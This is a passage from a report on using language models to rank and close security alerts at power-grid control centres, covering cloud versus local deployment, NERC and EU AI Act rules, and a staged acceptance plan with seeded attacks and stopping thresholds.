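A defensible compromise is to let the model request reversible actions outside the control network from a short list that engineers have approved. For example, it might suspend a contractor's remote session for 15 minutes. Ordinary software would check the request against a daily limit, and the session would resume unless a person extended the suspension. The suspension could still interrupt an urgent repair, so the control room should be able to cancel it immediately.

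### Running the model in the cloud or on site

| | Cloud model | Local model |
|---|---|---|
| Data exposure | Plant data leaves the company and may come under foreign law | Data stays on machines that the company has to protect |
| Delay | The network and the provider's queue add time | No outside network, but modest hardware may answer slowly |
| Capability | The strongest models are available | The choice depends on which models the owner can download and has the hardware to run |
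| Loss of connection | The model is unavailable | The model keeps working |
| Updates | The provider largely decides when the model changes | The owner decides |

Data exposure is a particular problem for alert triage. CISA and ASD's ACSC want operators to protect network diagrams, equipment inventories and safety documentation above all, because these stay useful to an attacker for years. An LLM needs the same documents to judge whether a command makes sense, so giving a cloud model more context also gives its provider more information that an intruder would want.

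Stewart and colleagues choose where to run a model according to the consequences of failure. They recommend public clouds for low-consequence uses, a company's own servers for more serious ones, and models built into field devices for the most serious, where a decision cannot wait for a distant computer. For moderate consequences, they also consider a hybrid arrangement suitable, in which the utility keeps its records on site and queries a model in the cloud. This reduces exposure, but the utility still sends some plant data off site with each query.

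Delay matters less for triage than for control. An analyst will hardly notice an extra second, but Stewart and colleagues give the example of a battery controller that has to respond within one second and whose data takes five seconds to arrive.

Local models are not necessarily much worse than hosted ones, and size is a poor guide to performance. In the AIDA tests, a small downloadable model matched GPT-4.1, while a far larger one did much worse. A utility therefore has to test candidate models on its own task. Stewart and colleagues also warn about dependence on foreign models and chips, which running a model locally does not remove.

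Loss of connection matters more than its place in the table suggests. Operators often disconnect from the internet in response to an intrusion, and they would then lose access to a cloud model when the alerts matter most. A local model is therefore probably the better default for ranking alerts at a control centre, if it passes the same tests. A cloud model can still help with work that involves no plant data, such as summarising public reports on new attacks.

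### Binding rules in North America and the European Union

American rules will soon require many grid companies to look for unusual traffic inside their control networks, but they do not specify what technology to use. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them for the United States. NERC's *CIP-015-1* requires companies to collect network data, protect it against unauthorised deletion or change, detect anomalous activity and evaluate what they find. According to a commentary on the industry site Energy Central, nearly all of NERC's security standards predate generative AI and contain nothing for or against it.

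FERC approved this first version in *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025) and told NERC to extend the standard to supporting systems such as firewalls and login servers. FERC approved the extended version, CIP-015-2, on 10 August 2026.

None of this is enforceable yet. According to Dragos' *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2* (2026), control centres must comply with the first version of the standard from 1 October 2028. The second version replaces it a year later and extends to other sites, including many substations, in 2030 and 2031. Dragos, which sells monitoring for this purpose, also reports that only 46% of the sites it assessed had adequate network monitoring, a figure that may not represent the industry.

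The standard applies only to the more important parts of the high-voltage grid, not to waterworks or most local power distribution. Canadian provinces have their own procedures. In Ontario, the review period for the second version ran until 31 October 2026, according to IESO's *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard* (2026).

CIP-015-1 requires a company to keep network data about an anomaly only until it has finished dealing with that anomaly, and it need not keep data unrelated to any detected anomaly. If a model wrongly closes an alert, the company could delete the evidence and still comply. A company that lets an LLM dismiss alerts should keep this data much longer, perhaps for a year, so that staff can reopen old cases. The standard also accepts configuration settings as evidence of compliance. For an LLM, these should include the model version and the prompt.

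The EU AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is intended to be a "safety component" in supplying electricity, water, gas or heating. Under Recital 55 of the 2024 text, components intended solely for cybersecurity do not count as safety components. Recitals guide how a law is interpreted but are not binding like its articles. On this reading, a model that explains or ranks security alerts falls outside the high-risk class. A model that can block a trip command is much harder to describe as "solely" for cybersecurity, even if the vendor labels it that way.

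High-risk systems carry duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. An amendment has postponed these duties for this group from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). It took effect on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Operators should take legal advice on the amended text before connecting a detector to equipment.

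### What utilities and laboratories are known to use

Most publicly described AI in the power industry does something other than detect intruders. Stewart and colleagues give several examples. Dairyland Power Cooperative launched VoltWrite, a private generative AI service that it also sells to other rural cooperatives. One of its uses is supporting field inspectors who wear augmented-reality glasses. Its promoters describe it as "secure". California's grid operator is piloting OATI Genie, an assistant that helps staff work through outage reports. GE Vernova's assistant at two gas power plants, which Fu and Gabriel described, answers questions and does not look for attacks.

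*AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. Department officials also say AI has helped find weaknesses in the grid and model how critical systems depend on each other (Federal News Network, *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations*, 2026). None of these uses involves detecting an attack in progress.

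Stewart and colleagues describe research systems in which a small classifier detects attacks on grid control and an LLM explains them, but they do not describe a utility that relies on such a system. Their treatment of security monitoring is also careless in places. For example, in an appendix on what can go wrong, the row for cybersecurity operations is about thermostats and household demand.

Vendors make larger claims. The GuidePoint Security consultant quoted by Alspach argues that AI agents now make it practical to build protection for equipment with only a dozen installations in the world. This is plausible, since writing a custom detector used to cost too much for such a small market, but he gives no test results. Experts in the same article say plant staff need a central role in deciding how to use AI, because interrupting a physical process has consequences.

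### Keeping the skills that the fallback needs

Nearly every fallback in the first table depends on people who can do the work without the model. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that heavy reliance on AI may cause staff to lose the manual skills they need when it fails. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* lists an article on a New York audit of utilities' use of AI, which cited "growing dependency" as a risk.

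One skill at stake is running the plant by hand, which restored power in Ukraine in 2015. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security*, cites a SANS survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. The blog took the figure from an industry coalition's report, and AI is not necessarily the cause of the low percentage. Still, it means that returning to manual operation is only a short-term answer at most plants.

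The other skill is investigating an alert without help, which a triage agent affects more directly. Junior analysts learn what normal traffic looks like by closing hundreds of harmless alerts, and a plant hands that work to the model first. After a few years, the plant may have nobody who can recognise a wrong dismissal. One remedy is to switch the model off for one shift each month and count how many staged attacks the analysts find. If the count falls from one quarter to the next, the plant should switch the model off more often.

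### An acceptance plan for one utility

A hypothetical regional grid company has one control centre and 60 substations. Its detectors raise 200 alerts a day, and its two analysts can investigate about 40 of them properly. The company wants an LLM to rank the alerts and perhaps later to close routine ones.

Before the trial, the company writes down the roles the model may have and a short list of protected alerts that it may never close. The model runs on a server in the business network and receives data over a one-way link. All existing alarms continue as before.

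1. **Silent trial, 90 days.** The model judges all 18,000 or so alerts, but the analysts do not see its verdicts. The company extends the trial if it has not included a storm and a period of heavy maintenance. To pass, the model must escalate no more than 40 alerts on at least 85 of the days and answer 99% of alerts within two minutes.

Stewart and colleagues suggest giving the AI more autonomy once it has, for example, been correct 99% of the time in a pilot. That is a poor threshold here, because real attacks are so rare that a program that dismissed every alert would meet it.

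2. **Seeded tests.** The silent trial may contain no attacks at all, so an independent team stages 60 on a testbed. It places the resulting alerts, with all their supporting records, in a copy of the company's alert system. The attacks should come from many different families, chosen in the same way as in a test on unseen attacks.

The model may close alerts later only if it misses none of the 60 attacks. A model with a true miss rate of 5% would pass with a probability of 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. Even a model with AIDA's measured miss rate of 3.1% would pass only about 15% of the time. The company can allow one miss and keep the same assurance if it uses 93 attacks, but it has to choose between the two tests before it sees any results.

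The analysts judge the same alerts without the model. If they miss six, the company learns that it is holding the model to a stricter standard than its analysts currently meet.

3. **Visible advice, two months.** The analysts now see the model's ranking and notes. To measure over-reliance, the independent team adds 20 staged attacks with notes that wrongly call them harmless. If the analysts accept more than two of these notes, the company removes the notes and trains the staff before it tries again. A member of the team sits in the control room throughout to stop any response to a staged attack before it reaches real equipment.

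4. **Limited closing.** The model may close a few routine types of alert. Staff recheck a random 5% of the closed alerts, and the team adds 20 new staged attacks a month among the types that the model may close.

The company agrees on these stopping thresholds before the fourth stage:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The model closes an alert on the protected list | Stop all closing at once and find out why the software allowed it |
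| The model misses two or more of the month's 20 staged attacks | Stop closing and repeat the full seeded test |
| A recheck finds a real attack among the closed alerts | Stop closing and reopen every alert of that type from the past year |
| The model escalates more than 40 alerts a day for three days running | Return to the simple ranking |
| The model gives no answer within two minutes | Send that alert to the staff unranked |

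The second threshold is a compromise. A model with a true miss rate of 1% would cross it by chance in about 2% of months. If the miss rate rose to 10%, the company would have a 61% chance of noticing in the first month and an 85% chance within two. Staging more attacks would reveal a decline sooner but take more work.

**Retesting after each update.** An update is any change to the model version, the prompt, the input fields, the stored examples or the detectors that supply the alerts. The new version first judges 60 staged attacks and 2,000 old harmless alerts alongside the current version. At least half of the attacks should be new, because people will have adjusted the prompt to the old ones. The new version then runs silently for two weeks before it takes over. If a supplier withdraws the current version before the retest is finished, the model may not close alerts until the new version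 has passed.

The contract should therefore require notice of every change. Stewart and colleagues observe that small utilities often lack the bargaining power to make providers adjust their products, which is another reason for this company to prefer a local model.

Twenty staged attacks a month is 240 a year, a heavy load for a company with two analysts. Several utilities could share an independent team if the attacks stay secret from the suppliers. A company that cannot arrange this should not let the model close alerts. It can still use the model's ranking if someone reviews a few alerts from the bottom of the list every day.
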